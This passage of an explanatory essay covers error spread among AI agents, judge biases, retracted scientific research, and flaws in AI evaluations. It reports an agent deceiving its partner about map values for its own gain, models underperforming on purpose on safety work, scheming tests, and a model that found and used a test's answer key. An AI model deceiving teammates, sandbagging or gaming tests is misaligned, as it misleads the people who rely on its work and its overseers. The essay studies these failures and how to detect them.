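where b is the chance that a single message is enough. The researchers estimated b at 0.92 for teams that pass work along a chain and 0.37 for teams in which everyone talks to everyone. A single message is less persuasive in the second kind of team, but agents there receive more of them. With three senders, the chance of adopting the error is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. Agents hardly ever abandoned the error once they had adopted it, with an estimated chance of at most 2.5% per round.

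The formula treats three messages as three separate chances to persuade, even though all three come from one notice. It closely fitted the observed spread, as one would expect if the agents counted the messages as separate evidence, but this doesn't prove that they did. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's human participants did count overlapping estimates as separate evidence.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two packages, a supervisor hands out tasks to worker agents and collects the results. In both, an error planted with the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 10% of agents in one package and 16% in the other. The supervisors may have recognised the workers' errors or simply left them out of their messages. Either way, checking the supervisor's output would protect more of the team than checking one worker's.

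Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to correct over time. Their evidence is that a correction in step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and a correction in step 6 after 3.9 rounds. This measure would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately, so it shows that late corrections leave more contaminated work to fix, not that agents resist them.

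### When later agents correct earlier ones

Passing work from one model to the next can improve it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had teams of two or three models take turns writing about topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored the claims from 0 (fully supported by facts) to 1 (unsupported). In teams of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

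From one answer to the next, later models corrected or weakened 54.6% of claims and made 7.3% worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or went from right to wrong. Perhaps as a result, a separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A vaguer answer can score better on unsupported claims because it claims less.

The improvement may also have little to do with teamwork. Across the study, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first answers, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the average for third answers, both to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last. If Llama would have scored 0.272 on its own, the earlier answers did not improve its score. Changing the order of the models would have separated the effect of teamwork from the effect of which model answered last.

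Even so, the contrast with the planted notice makes sense, because a model is more likely to catch an error when it has another way to check the claim. Models are trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can recognise a mistake about it without help, but they have no independent information about whether a team has changed its data source.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reviewer had no such route. One agent turned a phone's specifications into an accurate technical report, another turned the report into an advertisement, and a product manager reviewed the advertisement. The specifications warned against using the phone at the beach or in a pool, but the advertisement dropped the warning and recommended the phone to adventurers. It also claimed, contrary to the specifications, that a digital zoom worked without loss of quality. The product manager, who received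 the advertisement but not the specifications, polished the wording and approved both mistakes.

Incentives can make this lack of access more harmful. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent could see the value of every square on a map and had to report the values to a partner that could not. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Across eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. In one run, which the paper prints in full, the informed agent understated the value of the best square in all four rounds and then took it for itself. The partner could not have discovered this from the messages alone.

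### A safeguard that tracks each claim

Xie and colleagues also tested a way to stop errors from spreading. Their software intercepts each message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed.

- If the record supports the claim, the software passes it on.
- If the record contradicts the claim, the software blocks the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence for the agent to rewrite.
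- If the record does neither, the software marks the claim as unverified or checks it against outside evidence, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.

The researchers planted errors in three packages and compared this software with three simpler defences: self-review, in which each agent rereads its own work before sending it; a guardrail that judges whole messages; and a block on unexpected routes between agents. The table gives averages across all the tests. A result counts as usable if the team finished the task and the planted error did not affect the final product.

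| Defence | Results free of the error | Usable results | Computing used per usable result, compared with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 1 |
| Whole-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 1.6 |
| Route control | 76% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Claim tracking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 1.7 |
| Claim tracking, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 2.4 |
| Claim tracking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 4.5 |

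The guardrail and the route control kept out most errors, but mainly by preventing the teams from finishing their work. Self-review kept 73% to 100% of results clean when the errors were bare false statements, but at most 19% when the same kind of error was presented as company policy or an urgent security notice. An agent that has accepted a claim because it looks official will probably accept it again on a second reading.

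The researchers then removed parts of their software to see which ones mattered. With no defence, about 2% of results were clean. When the software could identify suspicious claims but not block them, the figure was only 3%, even though this version used almost five times as much computing.

The strong results depend on having a reliable reference. The software checked uncertain claims with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company could build something similar for facts about its own data sources. Nobody has an equivalent reference for whether a new model would help a novice grow a virus, so many of the most important claims in an AI evaluation would stay unverified. Marking them as unverified would still be useful, because later readers could see that nobody had checked them.

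### Measuring a model judge's biases

The simplest test of a model judge is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. By this standard, GPT-4 was as good a judge as another human expert.

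An AI judge's agreement with experts is reassuring when the task is to predict which answer people prefer, but less so when the experts can be wrong, because a judge that shares their mistakes will score well. A high average agreement rate can also hide a bias that affects only certain answers, so researchers test for particular biases separately.

To measure authority bias, researchers have the judge grade the same answer twice, once as written and once with an expert's name or an invented reference attached. If a judge accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers as written and 65 with the expert's name, the name has raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Researchers should run the same test on correct answers. If acceptance of those rises from 80 to 95 out of 100, the name has made the judge more lenient towards both correct and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the judge's approval is then weaker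 evidence that an answer is correct, because a correct answer is 1.46 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, down from 1.6.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Researchers can compare the judge's choices with those of experts who aren't told who wrote each answer. If the judge prefers its own answers in 70 of 100 comparisons and the experts prefer them in 60, the 10-point difference suggests self-preference. For questions with known answers, a sharper test is to look only at cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong and its rival's is right, because choosing its own answer is then an error rather than a matter of taste.

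The two biases can combine. A developer might use its newest model to grade that model's own answers and describe the grader as its most capable. The grader then favours a familiar style, and readers trust the grades because of the description.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model as the judge avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but it may not help much if the two models fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are.

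Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or about 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it includes near misses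 that don't show up in the final answers.

Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Self-preference is then the extreme case of this bias, since the model most similar to a judge is the judge itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This makes it harder to fix an unreliable judge by replacing it with a panel of good ones, because a panel with correlated errors provides fewer independent judgments than it has members.

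More hopefully, the same study found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers gained more when the two knew different things. An evaluator choosing a second judge can therefore compare models on questions with known answers and pick a competent one that gets different questions wrong from the first judge. As with human evaluators, similarity on ordinary questions may not predict similarity on rare dangers.

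### Whether models notice a retraction

People increasingly ask chatbots to summarise research, and a chatbot that misses a retraction can repeat the retracted claims. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also asked the model whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, and its answers were yes or leaned towards yes about two-thirds of the time.

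GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and it had no means of looking up retraction notices. A current chatbot that searches the web could find them, so the failure rate today may be much lower. The study is still a warning about asking a model to judge a paper from memory, because the model's training data may include hundreds of articles that repeat the paper's claims but only one notice of its retraction, or none.

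Finding a retraction notice may not stop AI agents from accepting the retracted claim. Huang and colleagues invented a company that announced a revolutionary battery. The announcement was based on an invented paper, which its authors later withdrew because they could not reliably reproduce the data. Seven agents gathered popular news coverage and three consulted specialist sources. After five rounds of discussion, a summariser decided whether the company's claim was true, and accepted it in six of ten runs.

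The agents had information about the withdrawal. One that relied on popular coverage described it as the sort of hurdle every scientific breakthrough faces. In a run that ended with the wrong verdict, the summariser mentioned "recent setbacks" but pointed to continuing public and media interest. It treated the withdrawal as bad publicity, although the withdrawal had removed the evidence for the claim.

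Huang and colleagues suggest that the summariser was conforming to a mistaken majority, but their records do not fit this explanation well. In four of the six runs where the summariser was wrong, more of the agents' judgements were "false" than "true". In another run, most judgements were "true" and the summariser correctly chose "false". Its verdict therefore went against the more common judgement in five of the nine runs without a tie. The popularity of the story, or the confident tone of the agents that defended it, may have influenced the summariser more than the number of those agents.

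The remedy depends on the type of failure. A chatbot that lacks information about a retraction needs access to an up-to-date list. One that has the information but still relies on the paper needs to identify which claims depended on it. Evaluators can test for both failures by asking a model how confident it is in a claim before and after showing it the retraction notice. If its confidence hardly changes, and it has no other evidence for the claim, it has failed to take the notice into account.

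### When a model holds back on purpose

All these tests assume that a model is trying to do the job and may do it badly. A model could also underperform on purpose without any disclosure, so METR searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this.

Suppose a developer suspects that its model holds back on safety research. It could give the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. If the model completed 20% of the tasks described as safety research and 30% of the others, the safety tasks are unlikely to have been harder, because the tasks were matched.

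Poor work presented as an honest attempt could lead the researchers to conclude that a promising method had failed. An open refusal would do less harm, because they would know that the work had not been done.

This model fails on 70% of items even when it is not holding back, so a monitor that reads one piece of work at a time could easily miss the pattern. If the items were independent, an evaluator would need about 290 of them under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5% significance level.

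This kind of comparison can reveal a pattern that no single piece of work would show, but only if someone suspects which descriptions matter. A developer that uses a model to grade safety tests could test the grader this way, giving it identical answers and changing only the stated purpose of the grades.

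## What happens to retracted research

When a published finding proves unreliable, its authors or the journal can retract it, and later citations show who still relies on it. Science is therefore a better field than most for measuring what happens after a trusted source fails. Most of the measurements come from medicine, where a false result can change how doctors treat patients.

### How a claim can outgrow its evidence

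A claim can become accepted on very little evidence even without a retraction. One such claim is that muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, and are damaged by it, in people with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg (2009) traced the claim's history in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collecting the 242 papers that had discussed it by October 2007 and mapping the 675 citations among them.

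Four papers reported experimental data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these experiments. The laboratory behind those four papers also wrote two of the neglected ones, so loyalty to it doesn't explain the imbalance.

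Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation chains rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Chains can multiply this quickly without any new evidence. If a review article cites ten papers and twenty later papers cite only the review, those citations create 200 two-step chains. In Greenberg's network, 63% of all chains passed through a single review, and 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group.

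Some authors changed the claim as they repeated it. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Another team found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three papers cited this result as confirmation. Greenberg found similar distortions in eight of nine successful grant applications, so the belief also influenced which research was funded.

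Greenberg suggested that the belief might be an information cascade. In theory, one contrary result can end a cascade, but here six contrary results had little effect, probably because many authors never learned of them. No review article mentioned them. Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who cited supportive data also cited comparable critical data. In that network, five of the six contrary papers ranked as authorities under the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

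Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and one claim can't show how common the problem is. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, found the same pattern in a different field. They traced two figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. About 80% of the citation chains for the first figure, and 60% for the second, ended in a document that either lacked the figure or gave it without data or a source. From the available data, they estimated that the true value could be anywhere from 18% to 50% for the first figure and from 45% to 90% for the second. Both figures may be roughly right, but their repetition in thousands of documents is hardly any evidence of that.

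### One falsified trial

In 2005, Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues published a trial that seemed to show that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their university later determined that Matsuyama had falsified data, and the journal *Chest* retracted the paper in October 2008.

By the end of 2019, at least 148 publications had cited the trial, 116 of them after the retraction. Among 112 of these later publications, only five mentioned the retraction, and one research group had written three of the five. Another 44 described the trial's methods or results in detail as if they were genuine.

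The false results also reached people who never cited the trial. Among 152 publications that cited one of these detailed descriptions, 23 repeated claims that seemed to come at least partly from Matsuyama's data, and 18 of those had relied on a single review article. For example, an Irish sports nutrition shop told athletes that omega-3 fats were sometimes given to patients with the lung disease, and its source was an article that described the falsified results as real. This is cascading deference, and the shop's owners would have found nothing wrong if they had checked whether that article was still in good standing.

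Even a careful reader could have missed the retraction. In 2020, the retraction notice appeared above the paper in searches for its title on only four of twelve platforms. On ScienceDirect, a large database of journal articles, the notice was the 82nd result. Chatbots can also fail to mention retractions, as the tests of GPT-4o-mini showed. Authors who wanted evidence on the question also had nothing better to cite, because nobody had published another randomised trial with the same aims.

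### From retracted trials to medical guidelines

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined the problem on a much larger scale in the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They studied randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Doctors usually rely on many such trials together, through systematic reviews, which gather all the trials that can be found on a question, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of those trials into a single estimate.

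1. The researchers found 1,330 retracted trials in a database kept by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions.
2. They searched more than 82,000 citations of these trials and identified 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis.
3. They recalculated 4,095 meta-analyses from the original data and reproduced the published result in 3,902. They then recalculated those 3,902 without the retracted trials.
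4. They searched for medical guidelines that had used the most seriously affected reviews.

Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, so a treatment that had seemed better than its rival might now seem worse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, moving the result across the conventional line between findings that could easily be due to chance and those that could not. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages account for many of the meta-analyses sharing a trial or coming from the same review.

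Not all of the 8.4% were reversals. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, and Xu and colleagues counted this as a change in both direction and significance. These cases could make up about half of the 392 changes in direction and most of the 218 meta-analyses in which both changed. Losing all the evidence for a treatment is serious, but it doesn't show that the treatment does harm.

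The results of small meta-analyses were the most likely to change direction. The odds were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with twenty or more. Results about the harms of treatments changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%), partly because fewer trials report harms.

The 218 worst-affected meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. Xu and colleagues say that one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 retracted trials that entered any review, a quarter of the total.

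A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery shows how hard it is to judge the damage from retractions. It cited a review that compared two anti-nausea drugs, droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials in the review, nausea was 36% more common among patients given droperidol. Across the three trials that remained after the retractions, there was no clear difference. The guideline did not use this comparison, but it also cited the review when it said that "valid meta-analyses" had established the safety of anti-nausea drugs. All eight trials behind the review's estimate of droperidol's effect on dizziness have since been retracted, so the safety claim has lost some of its cited evidence, though the drugs may still be safe.

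### What the critics said

Several researchers published responses to *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. He, Zhai and Zhang objected that a guideline can cite an affected review without giving bad advice, because the experts who write guidelines also consider other evidence and patients' preferences. They noted that neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed in about four-fifths of the meta-analyses, and suggested giving more weight to outcomes such as death than to minor ones. Their objection is fair, because Xu and colleagues showed that affected evidence reached 157 guidelines, but not how many recommendations would change without it.

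Mol, a researcher in women's health, replied that many of the changes in significance were to be expected, because removing any trial leaves less data. Suppose a pooled effect is 2.1 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, which puts it just above the significance threshold of 1.96. If a fifth of the data is removed and the estimate stays the same, the ratio falls to about 1.9 and the result is no longer significant. Mol was more concerned about the changes in direction and size.

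Xu and colleagues could have measured this effect by removing a sound trial of similar size from each meta-analysis, but they did not report doing so. They did report separate results for trials retracted for reasons other than problems with their data, and the rates of change were almost the same as for the rest. This would suggest that much of the change comes from removing any trial, sound or not. However, the three percentages they give for these trials, and their confidence intervals, are identical to those they give for the benefits of treatments, so they may have copied the wrong figures.

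Researchers at CRESS, a French research centre, worked with Guillaume Cabanac on a smaller study, limited to reviews in 25 leading general medical journals. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published it in March 2025.

| | Xu and colleagues | CRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that included retracted studies | 847 | 50 |
| Meta-analyses recalculated | 3,902 | 166 |
| Reviews published before the retraction | 62% | 74% |
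| Meta-analyses that changed in statistical significance | 16% | 11% |
| Meta-analyses in which the effect changed by half or more | 16% | 19% |

The CRESS researchers also found that the new estimate stayed within the original margin of uncertainty in 96% of the recalculations. But in seven of the 50 reviews (14%), the findings in the abstract would have changed in a clinically meaningful way. The 14% figure is the better guide to practical harm, although the sample is small.

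In both studies, most reviews came out before the retraction, so checking the status of every trial on the day of publication would have revealed nothing wrong. Someone would have had to go back to the review later, which seldom happens. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

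### Why people never hear of a retraction

*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, uses a computer model to show that false beliefs can persist after a retraction for reasons other than people's refusal to accept it. In the model, everyone who hears of a retraction accepts it at once, unlike the participants in the belief-updating experiment described earlier.

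Each person in the model is in one of three states. *Neutral* people have heard nothing, *false* people believe the mistaken claim, and *retracted* people know that it was withdrawn. At the start, one person holds the false belief, another knows of the retraction and everyone else is neutral. In each round, two people who are connected meet at random:

- If one is false and the other is neutral, the neutral person adopts the false belief.
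- If one is retracted and the other is false, the false person learns of the retraction.
- In any other meeting, nothing changes.

The key assumption is that people share news with anyone but mention a retraction only to someone who believes the original claim, because nobody else would find it relevant. This gives the false claim a large early advantage. In a group of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, 4,950 pairs are possible. At the start, meetings between 98 of those pairs would spread the false belief, and a meeting between only one pair would spread the retraction.

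A retraction would eventually reach everyone who held the false belief if people never stopped sharing what they knew, but people lose interest in old news. When LaCroix and colleagues let each person share a piece of news for only a limited number of rounds, some people kept the false belief permanently, because everyone who could have corrected them had stopped talking about it. In a group of 100, someone who shares news for 200 rounds has only about four conversations about it. With a much shorter limit, neither the claim nor the retraction spread. False beliefs were most common at intermediate limits, when people talked long enough to spread the claim but not the retraction.

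Delay can therefore help a retraction spread. Suppose the claim has already reached 99 of the 100 people when the last person learns of the retraction. Now 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs would spread the retraction instead of one, so it is 99 times as likely to spread in the next round. In simulations limited to 200 rounds, later retractions left fewer people with false beliefs at the end.

This is not a good reason to delay a retraction, because delay usually increased the number of people who believed the claim at some point and how long they believed it. A doctor who treats patients on the basis of a false result during the delay gains nothing from a more thorough correction afterwards. An evaluator could get the benefit without the delay by announcing a retraction immediately and repeating it after more people have seen the original report. LaCroix and colleagues similarly suggest that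 journals and search engines should keep telling people about retractions indefinitely, since individuals won't.

The original source also appears to be the best one to issue a correction. In the model, fewer people ended up with a false belief when the person who had started it issued the retraction than when someone elsewhere in the network did. The retraction could follow the same routes as the claim and catch up with it. In networks where a few people have most of the connections, a founder corrected an error more effectively than a newcomer did, although the founder had the further advantage of more connections. When the population was split into two groups that rarely talked to each other, a retraction that began outside the claim's original group was slow to reach the people who needed it.

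The model leaves out degrees of confidence, reputations to protect and any journal that can reach all its members at once. Real scientists sometimes keep citing their own retracted work, so the scientist best able to correct an error may be the least willing to do so. LaCroix and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, one of which has since been tested.

### Whether famous findings are easier to retract

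If retractions spread best among people who already know the claim, widely known findings should be easier to retract than obscure ones. Memon, West and O'Connor tested this in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, using 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. They matched each one with unretracted papers from the same year, journal and field that had the same number of citations up to the year of the retraction. They then used citations to the matched papers over the next five years to estimate how many the retracted paper would have received without the retraction.

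They measured the drop in citations both as a number and as a percentage, because either measure alone can mislead. A paper that receives 60 citations instead of 100 loses 40 citations, or 40%, while a paper that receives one instead of two loses only one citation, or 50%.

The prediction did well on the first measure. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost, and the differences between all the groups were statistically significant. The second measure gave weaker support. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than those with one to eight, but papers in between did not differ significantly from either group. Papers that nobody had cited did not fit the pattern. Around the time of their retraction, papers also received about one extra mention in the news and on social media for every five earlier citations.

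These results fit the model, but they don't show that its mechanism is correct. Famous papers may lose more citations because journalists cover their retractions, whereas in the model people learn of retractions only from each other. Memon and colleagues also didn't test whether delay helps, since they compared well-known papers with obscure ones, not late retractions with early ones. The finding is still useful to anyone correcting an obscure report, because word of mouth is unlikely to spread the correction.

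Many authors can miss even a notorious fraud. The anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben was convicted in 2010 after fabricating trials, and journals retracted at least 21 of his papers. LaCroix and colleagues cite a study that found that, by 2014, only a quarter of the articles citing these papers clearly marked them as retracted. That share is poor, though much better than the five in 112 for Matsuyama's trial.

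A more recent study found that retraction had almost no effect on citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland (2026) followed 172 papers on trials by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of them, attached some other warning to 79 and done nothing about 70. Citations of papers with and without notices rose and fell in much the same way, peaking about four to five years after publication.

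Timing may explain part of this result. The notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were about to fall anyway. Asemi also wrote the papers without notices, so readers who had come to distrust this author would have cited both groups less. With only 23 retracted papers, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They believe their findings apply more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, is less convinced.

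### Whether telling people helps

People may rely on retracted work because they haven't heard about the retraction. Two randomised trials have tested whether telling them helps, with disappointing results.

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited 27 retracted trials by one research group as evidence. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45, in most cases substantially. Two of the 88 had already been corrected. In late 2020, the researchers sent up to three emails about each of the other 86, varying how many authors they wrote to and whether they included the journal's editor.

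They received replies about 44 of the 86. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made little difference. Neither step led to more corrections. A year after the emails, only nine publications had been corrected, and those with the most serious problems were no more likely to be corrected than the rest. Lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, because many authors replied but did not publish a correction. The trial can't show whether emailing works better than not emailing, since every group received at least one email.

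The second trial did include a group that received nothing. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested RetractoBot, a program that emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. They randomly divided nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the first group and sent none about papers in the second.

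Over the following year, the emails did not significantly change how often the papers were cited (estimated effect −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions in their email. This figure may be too high for authors in general, because there was only one answer for every sixteen emails and people who were surprised may have been more likely to reply.

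The emails may have had little effect because they went to the wrong people. They reached authors who had already cited a retracted paper and might never have cited it again anyway, but not those about to cite it for the first time. DeVito and colleagues also note that reference-management software increasingly warns about retractions. Such warnings would reach authors whether or not they were emailed, so the emails would make less difference.

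RetractoBot counted new citations of retracted papers, whereas the earlier trial looked for corrections to articles that had already cited them. An organisation that withdraws an AI evaluation needs both to stop new readers from relying on the report and to get earlier decisions reopened. The two trials suggest that an email alone is unlikely to achieve either. Avenell and colleagues propose marking every affected publication until its authors have dealt with the problem, which would warn readers in the meantime.

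### What citations and retractions leave out

Most of this evidence depends on counting citations, which are only a rough sign of belief. Authors may cite a retracted paper to criticise it or to explain why they left it out. Such cases seem to be rare, since *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* reports that over 94% of citations after a retraction in biomedicine do not mention the retraction. But an author can also copy a reference from another article without reading the paper, or cite it in an opening paragraph that has no bearing on the results.

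Citation counts can also understate the problem. A doctor can believe a false result for years without publishing anything. The Irish nutrition shop would not appear in a count of articles that cited Matsuyama's trial, because it cited a different article. A fall in citations after a retraction may also have other causes. Interest in most papers declines with age, and Memon and colleagues add that scientists may have suspected a bad paper before its retraction and already been citing it less.

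The number of retractions is an even poorer guide to the number of errors. Journals started 85% of the retractions in the study by Xu and colleagues, and trial authors started only 9%. Journals can be very slow to act. In July 2019, Avenell and colleagues reported serious concerns about all 172 of Asemi's trials to the journals that had published them. In their response to Xu and colleagues, they wrote that more than five years later, journals had retracted only 22 of the 157 trials listed in a major citation database. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times. Anyone who checked these citations against a list of retractions would therefore have missed 87% of them.

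Some of the 135 trials may be sound, since concerns about a trial don't prove that its results are false. But Mol cites estimates that 25% to 40% of randomised trials are not trustworthy enough to include in a review, and argues that unretracted fabrications are a much bigger problem than retracted ones. If those estimates are roughly right, removing only retracted trials leaves most of the unreliable evidence in place.

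Retractions can also be mistaken. In December 2012, *Nature* published a paper claiming that blocking a protein prevents one kind of cell death. The journal retracted it in February 2014, after several groups had failed to reproduce the result. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* notes that two later papers, by researchers unconnected with either side, suggested that the original result was right. Readers who took the retraction as proof that the claim was false may have been misled.

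## The record of errors in AI evaluations

AI evaluation has no established equivalent of Retraction Watch's database of retracted scientific papers. Errors come to light in blog posts, appendices and later reports, often disclosed by the organisation that made them. Some results are wrong and need replacing, for example because the answer key contained mistakes. In other cases the result is right but people have drawn a broader conclusion than it can support, so only the description needs to be narrowed.

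### Critiques of developers' reports

Developers publish test results to show that their models' abilities are not too dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that many of the scores looked high and that the developers seldom explained why those scores indicated safety. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described it as close to saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that o3 fell just short of giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what score would have changed that judgment. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores.

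Stein-Perlman also found signs that developers had not tried hard enough to draw out their models' abilities.

| Test | Developer's score | Higher score | Who obtained the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests of a Meta model | 5% | 100% | Outside researchers |
| DeepMind's test of AI research skills | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind, after allowing several attempts |
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR |

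Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in how the two ran the test may explain part of the gap in the last row. Meta had used its low scores to rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack them, but Meta's evidence could not have shown this. Anyone who judged the evaluation by whether the model later caused harm would have counted it as a success.

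Stein-Perlman admitted to picking examples of errors because developers published too little for a systematic analysis. The critique therefore shows that these errors happened but not how common they were.

Part of the critique is now out of date. Anthropic has begun to publish its reasoning as well as its scores, and to let outsiders review it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was 186 pages long and defended eight numbered claims about misalignment alone, so a critic could say which one was wrong. METR's later reviews show that the evidence has not always improved along with the explanations.

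Researchers who don't work for AI developers make similar mistakes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* previewed a review of 445 AI evaluations by Harry Mayne of Oxford University and colleagues, some at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring, scored it poorly and made "greater claims than the evidence warrants". If a paper never defines "reasoning", for example, readers can't tell what a high score for reasoning means. These faults don't prove that any particular score was wrong.

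In July 2025, researchers at the UK institute criticized tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. They wrote that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control condition, such as a version of the task in which the model had no reason to scheme. The researchers compared the tests with 1970s studies in which scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. They also wrote that some scheming studies were well designed, and praised one from December 2024 for its strong control condition.

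### Models that recognise a test

A well-designed test can still mislead people if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in ordinary use

In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it schemes less than 10% of the time in ordinary use. Suppose other evidence suggests that the model's rate of scheming is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use is then 25%, and the developer's claim is false even though the model passed the test.

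An average score across tests and ordinary use provably cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. For example, one model might be honest in every test and never in ordinary use, while another is honest half the time in both. If an evaluator averages equal numbers of tasks from the two settings, both models score 50%, and collecting more data for the same average would not help. The evaluator has to give the model matching tasks in both settings and compare the results.

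In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, had worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. On the affected questions, people who trusted the score as a measure of research skill were relying partly on the model's ability to find answer keys. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with ordinary research tasks, so readers couldn't tell how much to adjust the score.

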